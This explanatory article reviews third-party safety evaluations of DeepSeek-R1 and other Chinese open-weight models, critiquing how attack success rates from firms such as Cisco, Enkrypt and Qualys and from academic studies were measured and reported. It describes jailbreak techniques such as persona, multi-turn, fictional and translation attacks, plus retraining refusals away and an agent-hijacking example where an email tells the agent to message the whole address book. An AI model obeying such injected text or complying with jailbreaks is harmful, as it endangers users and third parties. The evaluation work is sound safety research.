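# Third-party safety evaluations of DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese open-weight models

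## What was released and what the tests measure

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before giving its answer. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it writes), run it on their own computers and modify it. Security firms began publishing safety tests of R1 within two weeks of its release, and university researchers and government institutes followed. Many of them reported that R1 complied with harmful requests more readily than American proprietary models did. Evaluators have since run similar tests on other Chinese open-weight models. The interpretation of the results depends a good deal on which DeepSeek product an evaluator tested and how.

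### The January 2025 release

The name "DeepSeek" causes some confusion. Bergmann notes in *DeepSeek*, an explainer for IBM, that the name refers to a company, its models and the chatbot that runs on them.

DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, or weights, in December 2024. It built R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet learned to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's technical paper (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two models trained from this base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, here mostly correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 through a longer series of stages that included training for harmlessness. The company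 collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to tell the two apart, and used that model's scores as a reward in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage.

On 20 January DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. It also released six smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs, so a test of a distilled R1 is partly a test of Alibaba's or Meta's model. R1 became available the same day on DeepSeek's website and through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The website, the API and DeepSeek's phone app are hosted services, meaning that DeepSeek runs the model itself and can add whatever controls it chooses.

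Outside researchers had several reasons to examine R1 quickly. It was cheap. HiddenLayer, a security firm, compared prices on 29 January and found that R1's output was about 27 times cheaper than that of o1, the OpenAI model whose performance DeepSeek claimed to match. R1 was also attracting wide attention. *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* (Daily Sabah, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's app became the top-rated free app on Apple's US App Store on 27 January. The same day, the chip maker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, which DW described as the biggest one-day drop for any company in US history. Cisco, the networking company, said it tested R1 because the model's performance had drawn attention and because it was unclear whether the new training approach had reduced safety. The weights were free to download, so researchers could test the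 model without asking permission. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their results on 31 January, eleven days after the release, and by 2 February Fortune (2025) had reported their headline figure, a 100% attack success rate.

Later evaluations also involve models from other Chinese developers. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3. Z.ai makes the GLM series, including GLM-5.2 from June 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which researchers both test and use to grade other models' answers.

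### Safeguards, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Suppose a developer trains its model never to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. A user who asks "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?" is making a direct request, which is a forbidden question asked without disguise. If the training has worked, the model refuses. This refusal behaviour is a model-level safeguard, meaning that it is part of the model's weights and is included in every copy.

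Whoever runs the model can add system-level safeguards around it. A filter might block answers that contain folding instructions before the user sees them, and staff might close the accounts of users who keep asking about aeroplanes. These safeguards stay on the operator's computers, so somebody who downloads the weights gets only the model's own refusals, and can then retrain it on a few aeroplane tutorials until it stops refusing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot apply monitoring, classifiers and bans to every copy of a public model, and that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI also lists what users gain from openness, such as private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a model that no provider can change or withdraw. DeepSeek's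 own *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that jailbreaks work on R1 and that further training of a public model could compromise its protections. It assesses the model's "inherent" safety separately from its safety with the company's risk control system attached.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Evaluators report one of two related numbers. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with or without a jailbreak. If the model answers 12 of 100 forbidden questions asked plainly, its compliance rate on direct requests is 12%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a compliant answer, as judged by a particular grader within a set number of attempts. If a jailbreak gets answers to 70 of the same 100 questions, the ASR is 70%. Having both numbers helps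 because a high ASR is weaker evidence that the attack works if the model already answered most of the questions without it.

Agent hijacking is a different kind of failure. An agent is a model with access to tools that let it read email, run programs or book travel for its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain text telling the agent to email everyone in the address book. If the agent does so, the attacker has hijacked it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation body within the US standards agency NIST, traces the problem to the way agents combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. A model that refuses every harmful request from its users could still fail a hijacking test, because the user's request is harmless and many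 of the actions an attacker wants, such as sending an email, look innocent on their own.

### Four choices behind an attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the evaluator's choice of requests, attack, number of attempts, model version and grading method. Changing any of these can change the rate a lot. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless comparisons of ASRs to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

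Many evaluators take their requests from HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 400 harmful behaviours for text models. They range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment. A quarter ask for copyrighted material, so a single score can combine reproducing a protected text with helping someone make a weapon. The team wrote the behaviours using the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide. Most of the behaviours would be objectionable anywhere, but Chinese models are still tested against a standard drawn from American companies' rules. Other request sets have worse problems. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had listed under prohibited political activities, and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

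The choice of attack affects the results at least as much. When CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new hijacking attacks specifically for one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. An evaluator using only the older attacks would have called the model fairly robust. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), also found that models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks spread over several turns.

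Then there is the number of attempts. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Suppose the aeroplane model lets the instructions slip once in a hundred tries. If p is the chance of success on one try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, even though the model is no weaker on any single try. They show the effect by giving Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. One of their graders, a Qwen model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted no successes in the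 baseline run, but counted successes on half of the requests when they sampled 100 answers to each. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack had 392 chances per request and its rival had one. Neither convention is wrong in itself. An attacker who can retry for free will retry, and CAISI argues that repeated attempts may give the more realistic estimate of risk. But one-try and best-of-many figures measure different things, and evaluators don't always make clear which one they are reporting.

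A safety result for one DeepSeek model need not hold for another, so the version tested matters. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It also matters who was running the model. An evaluator who queries a hosted service tests the weights together with any filters in front of them, while one who downloads the weights tests only the weights. Comparing DeepSeek's downloaded weights with a proprietary American API therefore compares one component with a whole system. For its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI ran the weights on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to rule out a faulty set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found that even the permitted answer length could, on its own, change attack success rates by up to 30% under the simple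 grading methods then in use. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which a reasoning model like R1 may use up before it reaches its answer.

A person or program must then decide whether the attack worked. The simplest grader is a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success. It would accept a useless answer such as "To fold a paper aeroplane, take some paper and fold it into an aeroplane." *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a stricter grader, which scores how useful an answer would be to the person who asked, and found that earlier automated graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work. In an extreme case from Nguyen and colleagues, phrase matching gave an average ASR of 96.0% for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, while their Qwen grader,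 which follows the StrongREJECT criteria, gave 2.7%. When they looked at the answers from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had simply translated the request back into English.

More elaborate graders make mistakes too, and each answer wrongly marked as a success raises the reported ASR. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six graders against human labels. HarmBench's grader agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the answers in one dataset. On a second dataset, which contained no outright refusals, the human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes reported by the grading method of JailbreakBench, another public benchmark.

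One might hope that such errors cancel out when an evaluator uses the same grader for every model. They need not. Let a be the true success rate of an attack on some model, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ASR one should expect to measure is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, an attack truly works half the time on each of two models, and a grader judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 46% for the first model if the grader counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successes. It is 60% for the second if those figures are 90% and 30%. The second model looks less safe only because the grader, though equally accurate on both, undercounts successes on the first and overcounts them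 on the second. With reasoning models, it also matters whether the grader reads the written-out reasoning or only the final answer. DeepSeek's own harmlessness training scored both the reasoning and the answer.

The choice of grader can change which model appears safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to identical answers from two Llama models. HarmBench's grader put the attack success rate at 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, a difference that could be chance. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% for the older model and 7.7% for the newer one, and a single human annotator's labels showed hardly any difference. Under all eight graders, however, an attack that edits a model's weights outperformed one that only changes the prompt by at least 58 percentage points. This suggests that a gap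 of a few points between two models means little until someone has checked the grader, though grading alone is much less likely to explain a gap of fifty points.

### Three explanations for the gap

A large gap in safety results between a Chinese open-weight model and an American proprietary one could come from open release, because downloaded weights come without the filters a hosted service can add. If so, any open-weight model should do worse than a hosted one, whoever made it, and DeepSeek's own hosted service should do better than a downloaded copy of the same model.

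The developer's priorities could also be the cause. DeepSeek may have put less effort into refusals than its American competitors, or its training methods may have weakened them. Cisco initially suggested something similar, and SecurityWeek quotes its view that R1's "cost-efficient training methods" may have compromised its safety mechanisms. If priorities are the cause, Chinese open-weight models should comply with harmful requests more often than American ones under identical conditions. A developer can put little effort into one kind of refusal and a lot into another, such as refusing questions that are politically sensitive in China.

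The gap could instead come from how the tests were designed. If so, it should shrink or even reverse when evaluators use different requests, attacks or graders, or give every model the same number of attempts.

The most common comparison is between Chinese open-weight models and an American hosted service. It cannot separate the first two explanations, because the developer and the form of release both differ. Separating them requires holding one fixed, for instance by comparing the Chinese models with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, or by comparing DeepSeek's weights with DeepSeek's app. Even then, the two may not separate cleanly, because planning to publish the weights can affect how a developer trains the model. It has a reason to train refusals harder, since its filters will not be released with the weights, but also a reason to put less effort into refusals, since anyone can train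 them away.

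## Security firms' red-team reports of early 2025

KELA, a threat-intelligence company, posted its findings on R1 on 27 January 2025, and Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Palo Alto Networks and Qualys had posted theirs by the end of the month. Another firm, Promptfoo, tested R1 for political censorship instead. These results are now dated, because DeepSeek has since released several newer models and the American models used for comparison are just as old. The firms' methods still matter, though, because the press repeated the early figures widely and later evaluators have run tests of the same kind.

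### A 100% attack success rate

The most famous figure comes from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024. The team randomly selected 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests and used an automated jailbreaking algorithm to test six models on them. HarmBench suits this purpose better than some of its rivals because it excludes requests that could be innocent in some contexts, according to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025).

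The team set every model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely word, which makes results easier to reproduce. Software then checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or less than 17 cents for each request to each model if that sum covers all six models.

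The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on R1. Cisco published the other models' overall scores in a chart, which reporters transcribed. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* listed 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Techzine and Futurism also attributed the 96% to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model like R1.

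The outlets report different attack success rates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro gave 26%, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36%, and SecurityWeek wrote that every model other than R1 and o1 scored between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own details support 36%. It reported that the attack worked on 87.5% of cybercrime requests to Claude and about 26% of requests in the other categories, so the overall rate must be higher than 26%. Seven successes on eight cybercrime requests and eleven on the other 42 would make 18 out of 50, or 36%.

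Cisco's test used 50 harmful requests, and the algorithm could try more than one jailbreak on each. Press accounts also described this imprecisely. Fortune described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* described it as 50 separate attacks, all successful. A score of 100% means that the algorithm eventually got an answer to every request, but R1 could still have refused most of the individual attempts.

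Cisco's score is harder to interpret because its post does not say how many attempts the algorithm made per request, or whether the team ran R1's weights itself or queried a hosted service with its own filters. Cisco also said R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request, but such an answer is not necessarily correct or useful.

### What fifty requests can show

Fifty requests are a small sample, so each score has a wide margin of error. Suppose that the attack would really succeed on 90% of requests like these. A run of 50 successes out of 50 would then happen only about once in 200 tests, since 0.9^50 is roughly 0.005. At a true rate of 93% it would happen about once in 38. The standard 95% interval ends at the true rate that would produce such a run 2.5% of the time:

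p^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

R1's result is therefore consistent with any true rate from about 93% to 100%. The table uses the same method, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, for all six models. Each count is the reported percentage multiplied by 50.

| Model | Developer | Requests with a successful jailbreak | ASR | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
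| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% |

The gap between Llama's 96% and R1's 100% is no evidence that R1 was the weaker model. Their intervals overlap almost entirely. Assuming that both models faced the same 50 requests, their results differed on only two. If the models were equally weak, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so both would favour the same model half the time.

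Sampling error cannot reasonably explain the difference between R1 and o1-preview, because even the top of o1-preview's interval is more than 50 points below the bottom of R1's. The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is less clear. Their intervals just overlap, but the attack failed on seven requests to GPT-4o and on none to R1. If the two models were equally vulnerable, all seven failures would fall on the same model only about once in 64 times, so a real difference is likely, though its size is very uncertain. Fifty requests are too few to rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet against o1-preview.

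Results for single categories of harm are even less certain. If Claude's 87.5% on cybercrime represents seven of eight requests, its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from choosing 50 requests at random. They do not cover grading mistakes or the possibility that this algorithm suited some models better than others. A larger sample would narrow the intervals without fixing either problem.

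### The effect of repeated attempts

The formula for repeated attempts from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how far retries can push up a score like Cisco's. If each independent attempt on a request has a 10% chance of success, 30 attempts give

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

so a model that resists nine attempts out of ten ends up with an ASR of 96%.

With the same 30 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt gives an ASR of 26%, and a 20% chance gives 99.9%, very close to the scores of o1-preview and R1 respectively. Cisco did not publish its number of attempts, so 1%, 10% and 20% are not estimates of the real rates for o1-preview, Llama and R1. But the example shows that an ASR of this kind can obscure large differences between models near the top of the scale. A model that fails on 20% of attempts scores only four points worse after 30 attempts than one that fails on 10%.

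Independence is a strong assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt to the model's replies, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. For example, if one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average chance per attempt is still 10%, but the ASR stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. Temperature matters too, because at temperature 0 the same prompt should produce much the same answer each time. Cisco's algorithm could therefore gain little from repetition and had to vary its prompts.

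Experiments show that the effect is large in practice. In an earlier benchmark, Llama 2 answered 31% of 160 requests when asked once and without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, also without a jailbreak, and counted at least one success on 83%. That is close to the 88% that the best of the original benchmark's 17 jailbreak methods scored on that model, though the two teams used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

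The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that rephrases requests beat an attack based on fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. The team then allowed each attack up to five answers per request. This gave the fictional attack more answers than before and the rephrasing attack a smaller search, and the rephrasing attack fell 50 points behind.

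None of this makes Cisco's comparison itself unfair. If the algorithm had the same budget on all six models, o1-preview resisted it far better than R1 did. But the result does not show that R1 answers any harmful question put to it, though the headline is commonly read that way. Cisco's post gives no compliance rate for harmful requests made directly, without the algorithm.

### The claim about cheap training

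Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have weakened R1's safeguards. It named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model checking its own written reasoning) and distillation.

Cisco's test could not show whether DeepSeek's training methods caused R1's result. The six finished models it compared, from five companies, differed in size, training data, safety training and the filters around them, as well as in training cost and method. To isolate the training method, a researcher would have to train the same base model in two ways, keep the safety training the same, and attack both versions. Running the attack algorithm on DeepSeek's V3, which shares a base model with R1, would have been an easier but weaker check. Cisco did neither, and ITPro noted that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's training techniques to the result.

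Parts of Cisco's suggestion do not fit what is known about the models. DeepSeek used distillation to make the smaller models, so it is hard to see how distillation could have weakened R1 itself. Reasoning cannot be enough to ruin a model's safeguards, because o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the test, had the best score. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. Techzine took Cisco to mean that the new training had undermined V3's safeguards, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, not from the finished V3.

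Cisco executive DJ Sampath gave WIRED a different explanation, quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He said that building R1 might have been cheaper, but that the investment had "perhaps not gone into" safety and security. If he is right about DeepSeek's priorities, a company could use the same cheap methods and still get a safer model by spending more on safety training, but that spending might not help much if the methods themselves make models less safe. Cisco's data are consistent with both explanations, and also with R1 having weaker filters around it.

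### Ratios and base rates

The other widely repeated figure came from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security and compliance software for AI systems. In a press release of 31 January, it said R1 was "11x more likely" to generate harmful content than OpenAI's o1 (Enkrypt AI, 2025).

A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Eleven times" could mean 11% against 1%, or 0.11% against 0.01%, and the first would matter much more to a company choosing a model. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that 45% of its harmful-content tests succeeded against R1. These tests used jailbreaks, including fictional framing and an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies, so they do not measure how R1 responds to direct requests. The report gives the other models' results only as ratios to R1's, but their rates can be estimated from these. If 45% is eleven times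 o1's rate, o1's rate was about 4%. The next table applies this calculation to all five of Enkrypt's tests. The figures for o1, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are approximate because Enkrypt rounded its ratios.

| Enkrypt AI's test | R1 (reported) | o1 (implied) | Claude 3 Opus (implied) | GPT-4o (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Insecure code | 78% | 17% | 31% | 62% |
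| Chemical, biological and cybersecurity content | 13% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | 3% | almost 0% | 1.5% |
| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | 28% | similar to R1 |

R1 did badly on insecure code, but GPT-4o did almost as badly. R1 was no more biased than either OpenAI model. It produced toxic language at several times GPT-4o's rate, but more than 93% of the attempts to make it do so failed.

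Enkrypt's headline list also switched between competitors. It compared R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, with GPT-4o on toxic language, and with o1 on harmful content and insecure code. In each case Enkrypt picked the model that gave the largest ratio in the report. (Claude's rate of toxic language was so close to zero that a ratio would have been meaningless.) The list did not mention that R1 scored no differently from o1 or GPT-4o on bias.

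Ratios with a small denominator are also unstable. Enkrypt did not state how many tests it ran, but if it ran 100 per model, 45 succeeded on R1 and four on o1. One more success on o1 would then have lowered the ratio to nine, and one fewer would have raised it to fifteen. The difference between the two models would have stayed close to 41 percentage points in both cases, so it is the safer figure to quote here.

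The ratio alone conveys little, as the two most quoted reports show. In Cisco's test the attack succeeded 3.8 times as often on R1 as on o1-preview, and in Enkrypt's about eleven times as often on R1 as on o1. R1 looks much worse in Enkrypt's report by ratio but much worse in Cisco's by success rate, because there it eventually answered every request and the gap was 74 points. The levels differ so much because the firms used different attacks, requests and graders, and because o1 is a later model than o1-preview. Still, both firms found R1 the weakest, OpenAI's reasoning model much stronger, and GPT-4o in between. Because the tests were so different, their agreement on that order is better evidence than either headline number.

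TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* applied the "11 times" figure to chatbots in general, although Enkrypt had calculated it against a single model and its figure for GPT-4o was 2.5. Enkrypt also overstated its own findings. It had found that R1 tended to produce insecure code, but its article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), said that R1 was more likely to generate "functional hacking tools". Enkrypt's report describes no test of whether the code worked.

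### Individual jailbreaks and distilled models

Some firms set out only to show that particular jailbreaks worked, as KELA did in *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*, KELA got past R1's refusals with several techniques, including a persona-based jailbreak that had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023 and that OpenAI had since fixed. This suggests that DeepSeek had not trained R1 against attacks that were already public, which is a more specific criticism than a poor overall score. However, blocking one famous jailbreak does not make a model robust in general. Futurism reported that Alex Polyakov, who runs the security firm Adversa AI, told WIRED that every model can be broken with enough effort.

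KELA also objected to R1 showing its reasoning to users, which o1-preview keeps hidden. According to Fortune (2025), the firm argued that the visible reasoning can itself contain harmful material and helps attackers work out which prompts will defeat the safeguards. The argument is plausible, but to measure how much the display helps attackers, KELA would have needed to attack the same model with its reasoning shown and then with it hidden.

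Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tried three jailbreaks, including some that work over several turns of conversation, and published the results in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. The model had some safeguards, since it refused a plain request for a phishing email, but all three jailbreaks got past them in scenarios that ranged from malware to incendiary devices and drug production. In one case, an evaluator who scored only the first reply would have recorded a failed attack, because that reply was too general to help a criminal and the details came out only after follow-up prompts.

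Unit 42 reported "significant bypass rates" but published no rates, no number of attempts and no results for other companies' models. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It shows that a failure can happen, which is useful to anyone defending a system, but not whether the failure is common or whether another model would have done better. Unit 42 said that its jailbreaks had also worked on other language models. It acknowledged that some of the information it obtained is easy to find online, but argued that the danger lies in a model assembling it into usable instructions.

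Unit 42 also did not test R1 itself. It used one of the larger distilled models and wrote that it had no reason to expect the web-hosted versions to respond differently. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because the hosted R1 is a much larger model with different safety training, and DeepSeek can put filters around it.

The same problem affects the test by Qualys, a cybersecurity company, even though its sample was far larger than Cisco's. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports that 58% of 885 attacks succeeded across 18 types of jailbreak. Qualys tested the 8-billion-parameter distilled model based on Meta's Llama, which is roughly one eighty-fourth the size of R1. It did not run the attacks on the original Llama model, so the result cannot show whether or how DeepSeek's training affected the model's safety. The model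 also failed 61% of a second set of 891 checks, but these mixed requests about violence and illegal activities with tests for profanity, factual errors and unreliable legal information, some of which are unrelated to jailbreaks or dangerous requests.

Qualys reported the share of attacks that succeeded against a small distilled model (58%), while Cisco reported the share of requests on which R1 failed (100%), so the two figures are not directly comparable. If Qualys had tried all 18 types of jailbreak on every request, and had counted a request as a failure once any of them worked, its figure would have been higher than 58% and might well have approached 100%. Converting one figure into the other requires the results for each request, which neither firm published.

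Another vendor, AppSOC, reported a 91% failure rate on jailbreaks in *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model*. Within a few weeks of the release, vendors had published jailbreak success rates of 45%, 58%, 91% and 100%, all under the name DeepSeek-R1. AppSOC's *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Security Testing* cautions that the company's results may not hold for other versions of R1 and may vary by platform, and the same caution applies to the other three figures.

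### The firms' commercial interest

All of these firms sell security products or services, and several advertised them in the same documents as their results. Cisco's summary recommends third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells as AI Defense. That product's testing method resembles the one Cisco used on R1. Enkrypt recommends guardrails and continuous monitoring, which it offers. Unit 42's report ends with Palo Alto Networks' products, and Bachwani's ends with an offer of a 30-day trial of the Qualys software that produced the findings. These firms gain from alarming results and can choose not to publish reassuring ones.

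The objection has less force against Cisco's test than against the others. Cisco's team drew the harmful requests at random from a public benchmark, which left less room for picking ones that would embarrass DeepSeek. University researchers also took part. Cisco published scores that undercut its own account, since Meta's model did about as badly as DeepSeek's. Cisco arguably benefits if all models look weak, because its customers use American models too, so it has more reason to exaggerate every score than to exaggerate the gap between R1 and o1-preview.

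Cisco took its 50 requests from a public benchmark, but its post does not list them or the answers, and Cisco did not publish its algorithm. Other researchers can therefore run a similar test but not the same one. Enkrypt and Qualys used their own test systems throughout, and Qualys also used its own model as the judge, so readers have to take their percentages much more on trust than Cisco's.

The firms' commercial interest is clearest in their wording. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance". Llama resisted two requests out of 50. A commenter on the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not fared much better than R1.

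University groups, which had nothing to sell and so were less open to suspicion of bias, soon ran larger tests of their own on R1 and its distilled versions. DeepSeek's later models have continued to fail such tests. *Security Stress Test*, a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a publicly available jailbreak succeeded 100% of the time.

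## Academic benchmark comparisons

The academic studies of R1 used many more requests than Cisco's 50, and most explained how they graded the answers. They also measured how often DeepSeek's models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, posed the same requests in Chinese and English, and compared R1 with V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model built from the same base. The security firms had largely skipped these comparisons. Some of the studies' results conflict, especially on whether R1 is less safe than V3.

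### Ten times as many unsafe answers

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent the same 1,260 harmful prompts to R1 and to a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which OpenAI had provided through a safety-testing programme. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

A program had generated the prompts in November 2024, three for every combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. GPT-3.5 sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and unknown, and the researchers then read every answer marked unsafe or unknown. They confirmed 148 of the 161 R1 answers that GPT-3.5 had marked unsafe, but only 13 of the 20 from o3-mini. The final totals of unsafe answers also include a few that GPT-3.5 had marked unknown. Without the manual check, the ratio of unsafe R1 answers to unsafe o3-mini answers would have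 been eight to one. The researchers did not read the answers marked safe, so both totals could be too low.

The "R1" in this test was the largest distilled model, which has 70 billion parameters. The full R1 was too big for the team's computer.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI's API filtered the prompts sent to o3-mini. It rejected 565 of them (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. The study therefore compares DeepSeek's weights with OpenAI's whole system, as the researchers acknowledge. To produce as many unsafe answers as R1 without the filter, o3-mini would have needed to give them to 136 of the blocked prompts, or about one in four. That rate would be poor, but the data don't rule it out.

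The team's earlier tests of older OpenAI models offer a partial check, because OpenAI did not apply this filter to them at the time. On the same prompts, GPT-3.5 flagged 59 answers from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o as unsafe, compared with 161 from R1. R1 still did worse when neither side had the filter, but it gave about twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o, far below the tenfold difference.

### Direct requests and jailbreaks

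Arrieta and colleagues' prompts used role-play and persuasion, so they fall between direct requests and jailbreaks. Another group of researchers tested the two separately. They gave R1, V3 and two small American open-weight models 200 non-copyright requests from HarmBench, first as written and then with jailbreaks that R1 had generated. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, graded the answers.

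| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 0.5% | 73.0% |

Gemma refused almost every dangerous question when asked plainly, but it did no better than R1 under attack. Judged only by attack success rate, all four models would look about equally unsafe. That is roughly true when the user is a determined attacker, but Gemma is much safer than R1 for a teenager who types a dangerous question into a chatbot.

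*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* shows a similar pattern with OpenAI's models. It covers five distilled versions of R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and four older GPT models. HarmBench's classifier graded the answers, and the percentages for direct requests are consistent with a set of 320 requests. The distilled models complied with 34% to 42% of direct requests, while GPT-4 Turbo complied with 9.7%. A filter probably does not explain the difference, since the researchers say OpenAI's API added no moderation. But an attack that automatically searches for a working prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate to 57.7%, slightly above the 52.8% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

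In the same study, a persuasion-based jailbreak succeeded on 16% to 21% of requests to the distilled models, about half the rate of asking directly. The study's smaller differences deserve little weight, because its tables seem to contain copying errors. Both GPT-4 models have identical scores under two different attacks, and a column of DeepSeek scores appears twice under different attack names.

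*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest request set. The team, which included staff of the Chinese security firm 360, wrote 3,100 requests in both Chinese and English, based on a Chinese government safety standard, and turned 1,000 of them into jailbreaks. They tested the full R1 and V3. GPT-4o and a Qwen model graded the answers, and people checked all the jailbreak results and a sample of the rest.

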